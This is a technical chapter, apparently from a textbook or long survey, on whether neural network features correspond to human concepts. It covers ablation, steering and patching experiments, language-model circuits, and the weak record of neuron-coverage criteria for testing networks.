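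None of the three methods produces a complete list of concepts either. Probes and concept vectors cover only the concepts the tester thought to label. A dictionary can include concepts nobody labelled, but its training favours common ones. A concept present in one image in 10,000 contributes a thousandth as much to the average restoration error as an equally strong one present in one image in ten, so an autoencoder can leave it out with little increase in error. For a driving network, that concept could be a wheelchair user crossing at night. Someone reviewing every entry in the dictionary would not notice the omission.

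## Whether networks use the concepts found in them

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe can read from its layers, researchers change a hidden feature while the network runs and measure the effect on the output. These experiments have shown that some readable features strongly affect the output and others don't, and that an intervention can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works.

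### Changing a feature and measuring the output

Ablation switches a feature off, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering adds to the feature or multiplies it. Patching runs the network on another input, records the feature's value there and copies it into the original run.

Suppose a driving network gives a street photograph a braking score of 2.0. A "person" neuron has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5 to the score. Ablating the neuron lowers the score to 0.5, and doubling its activation raises the score to 3.5. In a photograph of the same street with nobody in it, the neuron's activation might be 0.2, and copying that value into the first run gives a score of 0.6. A probe could detect people equally well from a second neuron with the same activations but an outgoing weight of zero, yet all three interventions on that neuron would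 leave the score at 2.0.

Researchers can patch a direction in the same way. If *d* is a direction of length 1, and h_A and h_B are a layer's activations for inputs A and B, patching from A into B gives

h_B + (d·h_A − d·h_B)d

This replaces the amount of *d* in B's activations with the amount in A's, and leaves every direction at right angles to *d* unchanged.

An effect on the output shows that the network uses a feature, but not what the feature stands for. The braking score would also fall if the neuron detected anything tall and upright. Patching can help if the two inputs differ in only one property. If an engineer copies the activation from a photograph with a mannequin in the person's place and the score stays at 2.0, the neuron doesn't distinguish the person from the mannequin.

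### Two features for "green"

A feature's strongest examples can be a poor guide to its effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner asked a language model for the colour of grass and examined its features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Two features looked almost the same. Both were active on the same word of the prompt, had strongest examples about green, and made green-related words more likely. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

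The second entry fed later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting this entry changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features, only one of which affected the answer to a particular prompt. The language model Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group, with a score of 0 for always putting the right one first and 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.457 from the top examples alone, barely better than guessing, and 0.355 when it also saw which words and later features each candidate promoted. The researchers used few groups and chose them because their members looked alike, so the result gives little indication of how often a typical feature would mislead.

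### Selective neurons and important neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether a network depends most on the neurons that respond most selectively to a class. They measured selectivity with much the same formula that Gale and colleagues later criticised, then set each neuron to zero and measured how much the network's error grew. In convolutional networks, they set a neuron to zero at every position in the image at once.

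In a classifier of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between neurons' selectivity and their importance was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons hardly mattered. In a classifier of small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. In a much larger classifier, trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were also no more important than others.

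Morcos and colleagues also ablated growing numbers of neurons at random. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same layers and the same correctly labelled training images, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Heavy reliance on single neurons was thus a sign that a network would do worse on new images. This is a problem for testers, because a network would be easiest to check if every neuron had its own indispensable function.

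Ablating one neuron at a time can miss a feature that the network uses. Suppose a car brakes when the activations of two neurons add up to more than 0.5, and both neurons have an activation of 1 for a pedestrian. Removing either one leaves a sum of 1, so the car still brakes and each neuron looks unnecessary. If both are removed, the car doesn't brake. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work in which ablating pairs of neurons often did more damage than the two single ablations combined.

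Overall accuracy can also hide damage. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes an experiment in which ablating class-selective neurons made a network worse at particular classes, though not always at the class the neuron preferred. Gains on other classes often offset these losses. A neuron could therefore look unimportant if removing it caused as many new errors on pedestrians as it fixed on lorries.

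The basic finding has nevertheless held up. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating class-selective neurons in a fully trained ResNet-50 did less damage than ablating random ones. Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problems of single ablations by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that their networks did not need selective neurons and that selectivity sometimes made them perform worse.

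These results are only about single neurons and whole classes. A network without class-selective neurons still has directions for its classes, because its output scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer. The experiments also don't cover smaller concepts such as wheels, which Morcos and colleagues left out.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

A feature can be useful to a network without matching any human concept. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, images with small changes that people barely notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes them to "non-robust features". These patterns in the data predict the label well, but people cannot make sense of them, and a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

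"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether networks can learn to classify images from patterns people don't notice, by changing the training data instead of a hidden layer. For example, the researchers might alter a photograph of a dog slightly until a trained classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat". A person looking at this training set would think the labels were wrong. In one version, the researchers picked each new label at random, so what people see in an image didn't help predict its label. In another, the new label depended on the original class. If every dog had the label "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like to people would call ordinary dogs cats.

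Yet *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes networks that were trained on non-robust features and generalised to ordinary, correctly labelled images. These networks must have learned something real about cats from pictures that look like dogs. This undermines the argument that a network needs human concepts to do a human task.

The experiment doesn't establish how much an ordinary network relies on such patterns when visible ones are also available. Researchers also disagree about how strange the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary image features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial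 Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one network's weights rather than using such patterns directly.

Any of these could be right, and the assumption that useful features are concepts could still be false. Even if every invisible pattern were a fragment of a nose, a requirement that mentions dogs would not mention that fragment. A tester could find a feature for every concept in the requirements, show by ablation that the network used them all, and still miss other patterns that affect the output.

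### A circuit for choosing a verb

Recent work on language models provides stronger evidence that networks use readable features. In this work, researchers ablate everything except a chosen group of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". They measured this preference as *m*, the difference between the model's scores for the two forms.

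They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this difference, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates, and kept the highest-ranked ones as a "circuit". They then set every other neuron to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

Here m(none) is the difference when all the neurons are set to their averages. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula with the circuit ablated and the rest kept, so a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 for completeness. Suppose the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and everything except the circuit gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

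Around 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200, both measures were nearly perfect on new sentences. This fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues that a model can do without most of its weaker activations, but it is a stronger result about a single behaviour, because the rest of the neurons stay at their averages for the whole sentence.

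Circuits built from sparse autoencoder entries were no smaller than circuits built from neurons. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the output of a block of neurons, which adds the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons' own activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. If neurons work as well, a tester can avoid the disagreements between autoencoder dictionaries.

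The results have two limits for testing. Arora and colleagues chose these neurons for their effect, so the experiment does not show that any of them stands for "plural". Faithfulness is an average, so a circuit can score high and still fail on some sentences. If the model's preference is equally strong in 40 test sentences, a circuit that matches it in 39 and prefers the wrong verb just as strongly in the last still scores 0.95.

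In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied meaning with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, and then to Austin. From 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

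This shows that some neurons do what their descriptions suggest, but the researchers selected the neurons by hand, using fewer than a tenth of them, and chose a multiplier to suit each group. They had less room for choice when they tested one neuron on all 50 questions in their set. The automatic description of this neuron was roughly the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Multiplying its activation by numbers from 0 to 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions.

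### One neuron and two Johns

Neurons may look more orderly when described by what they add to the network's computation instead of by what makes them fire. Whatever text activates a neuron in a language model, the neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of its fixed list of numbers, *w*, to the residual stream.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Anyone who collected the texts that activate it would probably call it polysemantic. But in both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. Only negative activations matter in this neuron, so it adds −*w*.

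The estimate for contributions of this kind is that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes one thing in some texts and something unrelated in others, for example by adding *w* in some and −*w* in others. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. A single description of a neuron's output wouldn't be enough if the output meant something different in every layer that used it.

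Facts are more spread out across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So if an auditor ablates one neuron and the model still has some piece of dangerous knowledge, the auditor has learned very little about whether that neuron contributes to it.

Whether the "John" neuron counts as a match depends on what a tester wants to use it for. It is a good place to intervene to make the model say "John" less often, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do. But a monitor that used the neuron to detect password cracking would also flag text about the Gospel, because a neuron's contribution can be easy to describe even if the neuron isn't selective for any concept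 in the input.

### A patch that creates its own effect

Patching a direction can change the output as if it had changed a concept, even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a network small enough to calculate by hand. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden activations and returns *x*:

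(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The neuron h₃ carries *x* to the output. The neuron h₁ also contains *x*, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it is disconnected from the output. The neuron h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

For an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Patching the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also changes the output from 1 to 5, although neither neuron contributes to the output when the network runs normally. The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs, and the patch removes that difference by adding 2 to both neurons. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

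In a driving network, h₁ could be a neuron that responds to pedestrians but isn't used, and h₂ a neuron that never fires but would trigger the brakes if it did. Patching the two together would make the car brake, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the network uses them to recognise pedestrians.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then repeats one name and breaks off where the other belongs, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model normally fills in "Mary", and on average it considers the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Earlier work had found that it relies on whether the repeated name comes first or second. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that carries this information, then patched it between sentences that differed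 only in the order of the names. They looked in two places, the neurons of the eighth layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and the residual stream after that layer:

| Activations copied | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
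| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two names, so a fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. A fall of 46.7% from the usual preference would reduce the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. That is a large effect for one direction, but copying all the neurons, including that direction, slightly increased the preference for the right name. Most of the effect also disappeared when the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output was removed. In the residual stream, the effect remained in both checks.

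Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names and templates, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect. Similar patches made a larger GPT-2 model get facts wrong, such as putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and again the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. This may explain why other researchers could edit a fact in layers where the model did not seem to store it.

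### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions are facts about how the network works, and that there is no reason to expect a genuine feature to avoid the directions that later weights ignore. They apply the check to h₃ in the small network. Removing its disconnected part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. h₃ therefore fails the check, although it is the one neuron that everybody agrees carries the signal.

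The figure of 1.8 comes from using the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss even larger. The check still fails in the small network, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The network has only one output, so whatever remains of any direction has to point the same way. A real layer has hundreds of outputs, so the check can separate directions there, but the small network can't show that it does so correctly.

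Wu and colleagues also object that the direction among GPT-2's neurons changed at most 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. In their own work on another model, they typically changed about 85% of answers as predicted. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a network often share a signal, so a part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues' objection is weaker for the Eiffel Tower patches, which did change answers.

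Both sides expect such directions to be common, and a tester can learn from the example without deciding what to call them. In the small network, h₂ is 0 for every input, so the state (3, 2, 1) never occurs. The patch shows what the network would do in that state, but this is not evidence of how it handles any input it can receive. Before relying on a patch, a tester can also copy the whole layer, remove the disconnected part of the direction, and check whether the patched activations resemble any that real inputs produce.

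### Backup components and unusual activations

Networks can also compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found normally inactive parts of language models that take over when an ablation removes another part. To see how this might work, suppose a braking score is *p* + *q*, where *p* is a pedestrian neuron, *q* = max(0, *s* − *p*), and *s* is a second pedestrian signal. When *p* and *s* are both 1, *q* is 0 and the score is 1. If an engineer sets *p* to 0, *q* rises to 1 and the score doesn't change, so the neuron looks useless even though it normally supplies the whole score.

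The result also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. If the activation is usually between 4 and 6, setting it to zero puts the network in a state it has never been in, and the damage may come from the strange value rather than the missing information. Arora and colleagues therefore use averages in their main tests. But a neuron may never take its average value either. If its activation is 10 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.1. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that many of their neurons were zero on most images, so using the average added a small false signal to nearly every image.

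Steering tends to push activations further outside their normal range. Multiplying an activation by −4, the end of the range Arora and colleagues allowed, reverses its sign and quadruples its size. If that changes the answer, the neuron can influence the answer, but its influence at ordinary strength may be much smaller. A series of smaller changes gives better evidence, especially if the effect grows steadily and already appears at activations that real inputs produce.

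### Inputs nobody tried

Even a well-designed intervention measures a feature's effect only on the inputs the researcher ran. In Anthropic's example, a tester who asked only about the colour of grass would have found that one of the "green" features had no effect and might have dismissed it. The feature did have an effect on a question about colour codes, which more ablations on the grass question would not have revealed.

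Testing more inputs helps only if they cover the relevant conditions. An engineer might ablate a pedestrian neuron on thousands of daytime photographs and find that the car no longer brakes for any of them. That would be good evidence that the network uses the neuron by day. At night, the network might instead brake for the reflective strips on people's jackets, and fail to brake for a pedestrian in a dark coat.

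## Test coverage counted in neurons

Nobody can ablate a neuron on every possible input, so testers need some way to tell which kinds of input are still missing. In ordinary software, a code coverage report does part of this job by listing the statements that no test has reached. Pei and colleagues carried the idea over to networks by counting neurons instead of statements:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input activates / all neurons

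Neuron coverage is the fraction of a network's neurons that a test suite activates. An input activates a neuron if it raises the neuron's activation above a threshold that the tester chooses. This score and its many successors are easy to compute, but showing that a higher score means a better test suite is much harder, and most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't.

### Four neurons and three images

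Suppose a layer has four neurons and, unusually, each one matches the concept in its name. A tester runs three images through the network:

| Image | Nose | Wheel | Red | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Red car | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Grey car | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the images activate Nose, Wheel and Red but never Night, so neuron coverage is 3/4, or 75%. With a threshold of 0.25 it would be 100%, and with 0.85 it would be 50%.

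The threshold matters just as much in real networks. At a threshold of 0.75, a standard set of 10,000 test images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit classifiers that Pei and colleagues examined. At 0, their test-generation program activated every neuron outside the fully connected layers in about seven seconds, starting from nine images. Rescaling a neuron's weights can also change whether it counts as activated, even though the network's outputs stay the same.

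*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed finer criteria. It first records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data. Its k-multisection coverage divides the range between them into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage measures the share of regions reached outside that range, one below and one above for each neuron, and strong activation coverage counts only the regions above. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test input.

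If all four neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in training, the same three images would get these scores:

| Criterion | What the images reach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 3 of 4 neurons | 75% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 2 | 7 of 8 sections | 87.5% |
| Boundary coverage | 1 of 8 outer regions | 12.5% |
| Strong activation coverage | 1 of 4 upper regions | 25% |
| Top-1 coverage | 2 of 4 neurons | 50% |

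Only the Wheel neuron leaves its training range, when its activation reaches 1.2 on the red car. Some of these scores can never reach 100%. A ReLU neuron can't output less than 0, so if its lowest activation in training was 0, no test can reach the region below its range.

The clown that Pei and colleagues used to motivate their method shows a more serious problem. Suppose the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car, and the clown's activations are 0.9 for Nose, 0.1 for Wheel, 0.8 for Red and 0.1 for Night. Adding the clown to the test suite doesn't raise any of the five scores, because the face already activates Nose and the red car already activates Red. A photograph that takes Night to 0.6 would raise neuron coverage to 100%. A tester who follows the score would therefore add the night photograph, stop there, and miss the error.

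Ma and colleagues also count patterns, the different combinations of top-ranked neurons that a test suite produces. With the top two neurons, the clown still adds no new pattern. Red is also the second most active neuron for the ordinary face, with an activation of only 0.2, so both images produce the pattern of Nose and Red.

### A rule borrowed from aviation

Aviation guidelines for the most critical software require modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Under this rule, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a hand-written program brakes if there is a pedestrian or a vehicle ahead and the car is moving. Four tests are enough:

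| Test | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Moving | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the pedestrian, tests 3 and 4 only in the vehicle, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the car is moving. The outcome differs within each pair. With tests 1 and 2 alone, every condition and the decision would still take both values, but a tester couldn't tell which condition changed the decision.

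Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, treat a neuron, or a group of neurons, as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their criterion closest to MC/DC is sign-sign coverage, which requires two inputs for every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. Both neurons in the pair must switch on or off between the two inputs, while no other neuron in the earlier layer switches. Three variants accept a large change in activation in place of a switch in one or both layers. A test suite with full sign-sign coverage activates every hidden neuron at least once, so the criterion is stricter than neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.

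A neuron that stays on can still change a great deal, though, and this undermines an example that Sun and colleagues give for sign-sign coverage. Three neurons *a*, *b* and *c* feed a later neuron that computes 2*a* − 7*b* + *c*. For one input the three activations are 0.4, 0 and 0, and the sum is 0.8. For the other they are 0, 2 and 0, and the sum is −14. Both *a* and the later neuron have switched off, while *b* and *c* have not switched (a sum of exactly zero counts as on), so the pair satisfies the criterion for *a*. But switching off *a* could only reduce the sum from 0.8 to 0, at which the later neuron would still count as on. The change in *b* made the sum negative. In MC/DC, a condition that keeps its value cannot affect the outcome, but this guarantee is lost when the conditions are neurons.

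Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten digit classifiers and reached sign-sign coverage of 86.7% to 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of their test pairs contained an adversarial example, which they define as an image close to an existing one but with a different label. The program also kept each new image as close as possible to an existing one, so the search might have found many adversarial examples even without the coverage criterion.

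### Where the correspondence assumption enters

Computing these scores does not require knowing what any neuron represents. People rely on the correspondence assumption when they interpret a score as the share of a network's rules, or of the situations on the road, that the tests have exercised.

Pei and colleagues cite earlier findings that each neuron "tends to independently extract a specific feature of the input" and conclude that neuron coverage estimates how many of the network's rules the tests have used. To support this, they compared 200 pairs of handwritten digits in a network of 268 neurons, about 84 of which were active for a typical image. Pairs of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for pairs of different digits. The difference is evidence that the activations carry information about the digit, but not that any neuron is selective for a feature.

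Ma and colleagues make a weaker claim. They justify the criteria based on strong activations by citing research suggesting that "hyperactive neurons might potentially deliver useful learning patterns". Their k-multisection coverage rests instead on the statistical idea that activations inside the training range reflect the network's main behaviour and those outside it reflect corner cases. A neuron need not match a concept for this to hold, but its different activation levels must go with different behaviour, and a neuron that later layers ignore would fail that condition.

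Sun and colleagues write, "without loss of generality", that each group of neurons they consider "represents a feature" learned at its layer. If "feature" means only a group of neurons, as it does in their definitions, the assumption loses no generality, but full coverage then shows only that some groups of neurons switched along with others. They say they aim to test the effects of simpler features on more complex ones. To conclude that the tests have exercised how a nose feature affects a face feature, a tester would need evidence that one group matches noses and another matches faces.

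### Do higher scores find more faults?

When Ma and colleagues tested their criteria on the digit classifier LeNet-4, adding 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 ordinary test images raised strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%, and coverage with 10,000 sections per neuron from 39.7% to 52.3%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially means a better chance of finding defects.

The comparison also doubled the size of the test suite, and the paper's tables don't include a suite with 10,000 extra ordinary images. Size alone could have a large effect. If 10,000 activations fell uniformly at random across 10,000 sections, they would reach about 63% of the sections, and 20,000 would reach about 86%. The pattern counts are even less informative, because counting patterns is hardly different from counting images when nearly every image has its own pattern. In ResNet-50, a large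 photograph classifier, 5,000 ordinary photographs produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns, and adding 5,000 adversarial ones brought the total to 9,998.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raises a different objection. In a preliminary study, it finds adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while the available natural images cover very little of it. It suggests that earlier studies found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage.

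An experiment by Pei and colleagues fits this suggestion. Their program starts from an image that several networks classify alike. It then adjusts the image until one network disagrees with the rest, which reveals a probable error without a human label. A second term in the objective rewards the program for activating a neuron that has been inactive so far. Pei and colleagues ran the program three times without this term and three times with it, starting from 2,000 digits each time:

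| Run | Disagreements without the coverage term | Disagreements with it | Change in neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% to 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% to 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% to 70.2% |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by about 12%. Pei and colleagues reply that this count is a poor measure, because many disagreements can have the same cause, and that the coverage term made the images more diverse. Their objection to counting is fair, but they measured diversity as the average distance between each new image and its starting image, which rose by between 7% and 30%. That distance can increase even if all the images fail for the same reason.

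Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested more directly the effect of raising coverage. They added a term that increases neuron coverage to two well-known methods of generating adversarial examples, then measured how many defects the generated inputs exposed, how natural they looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread across the classes. In most of their settings, inputs with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and produced answers concentrated on fewer classes.

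The drop in defects found is somewhat expected, since a search with two goals usually can't meet either as well as it could alone. The loss of naturalness and balance is a stronger objection to neuron coverage. Together, these results are good evidence against generating tests to increase neuron coverage. They are weaker evidence about test suites that were not optimised for it, so a set of road photographs with 80% coverage could still be better than one with 60%.

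Neuron coverage also did poorly in other comparisons of test-generation methods. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) re-examines an earlier finding that coverage-driven methods were worse than gradient-based attacks at uncovering defects and making networks more robust.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) kept the test set fixed and examined whether networks with higher coverage were more robust. One measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change before the network's answer does. Neuron coverage correlated negatively with this score (−0.16 to −0.29) and had no significant correlation with another measure, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the output can change. On handwritten digits, no other criterion correlated significantly with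 either measure. On small colour photographs, the only positive correlation was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score.

A correlation of −0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation between networks. The study also compared different networks on the same test suite, so it doesn't show which of two suites would reveal more faults in a single network, which is what a tester needs to know. One network may have higher coverage than another simply because its neurons fire more easily. Most of the coverage criteria correlated with one another, with the exception of boundary coverage, so high scores on several of them are less informative than they seem.

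Some assessments were more favourable. Yan et al. (2020) found that criteria based on a network's structure complement non-structural ones, and identified situations in which each is useful. Surprise adequacy, a well-known non-structural criterion, measures how much a network's behaviour on a test input differs from its behaviour on the training data.

### Measuring the spread of a whole layer

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accept much of the criticism and attribute the problem to using the neuron as the unit of coverage. They argue that neurons in a layer are so entangled that none is an independent part of the computation. Unlike a program statement that never runs, a neuron below the activation threshold can still affect the output. In a small digit classifier they built, images of the digit 1 were enough to activate both neurons of the last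 layer, so neuron coverage was complete with the other nine digits untested.

Their alternative, neural coverage (NLC), measures how the activations of a whole layer vary together. For a layer with neurons *n₁*, *n₂* and so on, it adds up the absolute values of all the covariances:

layer score = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, so the score rises when activations are more spread out, as well as when neurons change together. Yuan and colleagues report that, in tests on nine networks that handled images or text, NLC was strongly correlated with a test suite's diversity and its capacity to reveal faults. Using NLC to guide changes to test inputs also exposed more varied errors and produced more natural inputs.

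A score that rises when neurons change together can favour the less thorough test suite. Suppose *p* is a pedestrian neuron and *v* is a vehicle neuron, and each has an activation of 2 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of the two variances and twice the covariance. One suite has two images, an empty road and a road with both a pedestrian and a vehicle. Both variances and the covariance are 1, so the score is 4. A second suite adds a road with only a pedestrian and a road with only a vehicle. The variances are still 1, but the covariance drops to 0 and the score falls to 2. The second suite covers more situations but scores lower, whereas adding a test can never reduce code coverage.

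### Language models in 2026

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, added the control that was missing from Ma and colleagues' tests. They examined seven criteria, including neuron coverage, the range-based and boundary-based criteria, NLC and a criterion based on causal relations between neurons. They used six language models, four classification tasks and two text generation tasks.

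For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then made small changes to words or letters and collected two more sets of the same size. In the noisy set, the changes did not affect the model's answer, as when "How" became "Htow". In the erroneous set, the changes made the answer wrong, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". If coverage is sensitive to faults, adding the erroneous set should raise it much more than adding the noisy set.

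Erroneous texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more on average than noisy ones. (The detailed results also give this figure as 0.28%.) By Ren and colleagues' totals, the noisy texts alone produced about 97% of the increase that the erroneous ones did. For most criteria the difference was small but consistent over five repetitions. One notable exception was neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 in GPT-type models, which rose by 4.1 percentage points with erroneous texts and 1.9 with noisy ones. Boundary coverage in the same models rose by about 22 points with either set.

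The criteria did much better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two repetitive suites, one the same size as the original and one larger, made by slightly altering a small sample of the originals many times. Coverage ranked the original first, the larger repetitive suite second and the smaller one last in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and type of model. For text generation it did so in 18 of 22. Size can't explain why the original came first, because the larger repetitive suite had more texts.

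A suite drawn from two classes was also expected to have higher coverage than an equally large suite from one class, and it did in 30 of 33 combinations. Anyone with labels could check class balance by counting them, so the result matters mainly for unlabelled texts.

NLC always gave the original texts the highest diversity score, but it put the two repetitive suites in the expected order in only one of five cases. Adding erroneous texts to the originals lowered NLC in every test, because texts similar to those already in a suite can reduce the variance.

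In a last experiment, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the generation of tests. Their program altered texts at random, kept those that raised coverage, and altered them again. Out of 10,000 new texts for the classification tasks, these numbers caused errors:

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
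| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage added 15 errors, which could easily be chance. The three criteria together raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, or 29% more errors, which is worth about four and a half minutes of extra computing. Ren and colleagues think that a weak signal from coverage builds up as the program repeats these steps.

Repeated editing could also explain some of the gain. A text that the program keeps and alters again will be further from the original than one altered only once, and the comparison without guidance seems to have altered only the original texts. A fairer control would keep the same number of texts, chosen at random, and alter those again.

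The six models date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest has 7 billion weights. Ren and colleagues' results were similar across model sizes, but they may not extend to current models.

### Two explanations for the weak record

Neuron coverage may predict faults so poorly because neurons don't match concepts, in which case a better unit might improve its predictions. Another possible reason is that testing concepts one at a time doesn't expose errors, even if every neuron matches a concept perfectly. A better unit would then help much less.

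Gale and colleagues found that even the most selective neurons in AlexNet were poor detectors of object categories, which supports the view that neurons don't match concepts. Yuan and colleagues' argument about entangled neurons supports it too. The diversity results are not evidence against this view, because a score can track diversity as long as different texts produce different activations, and random directions in a layer would probably also meet that condition.

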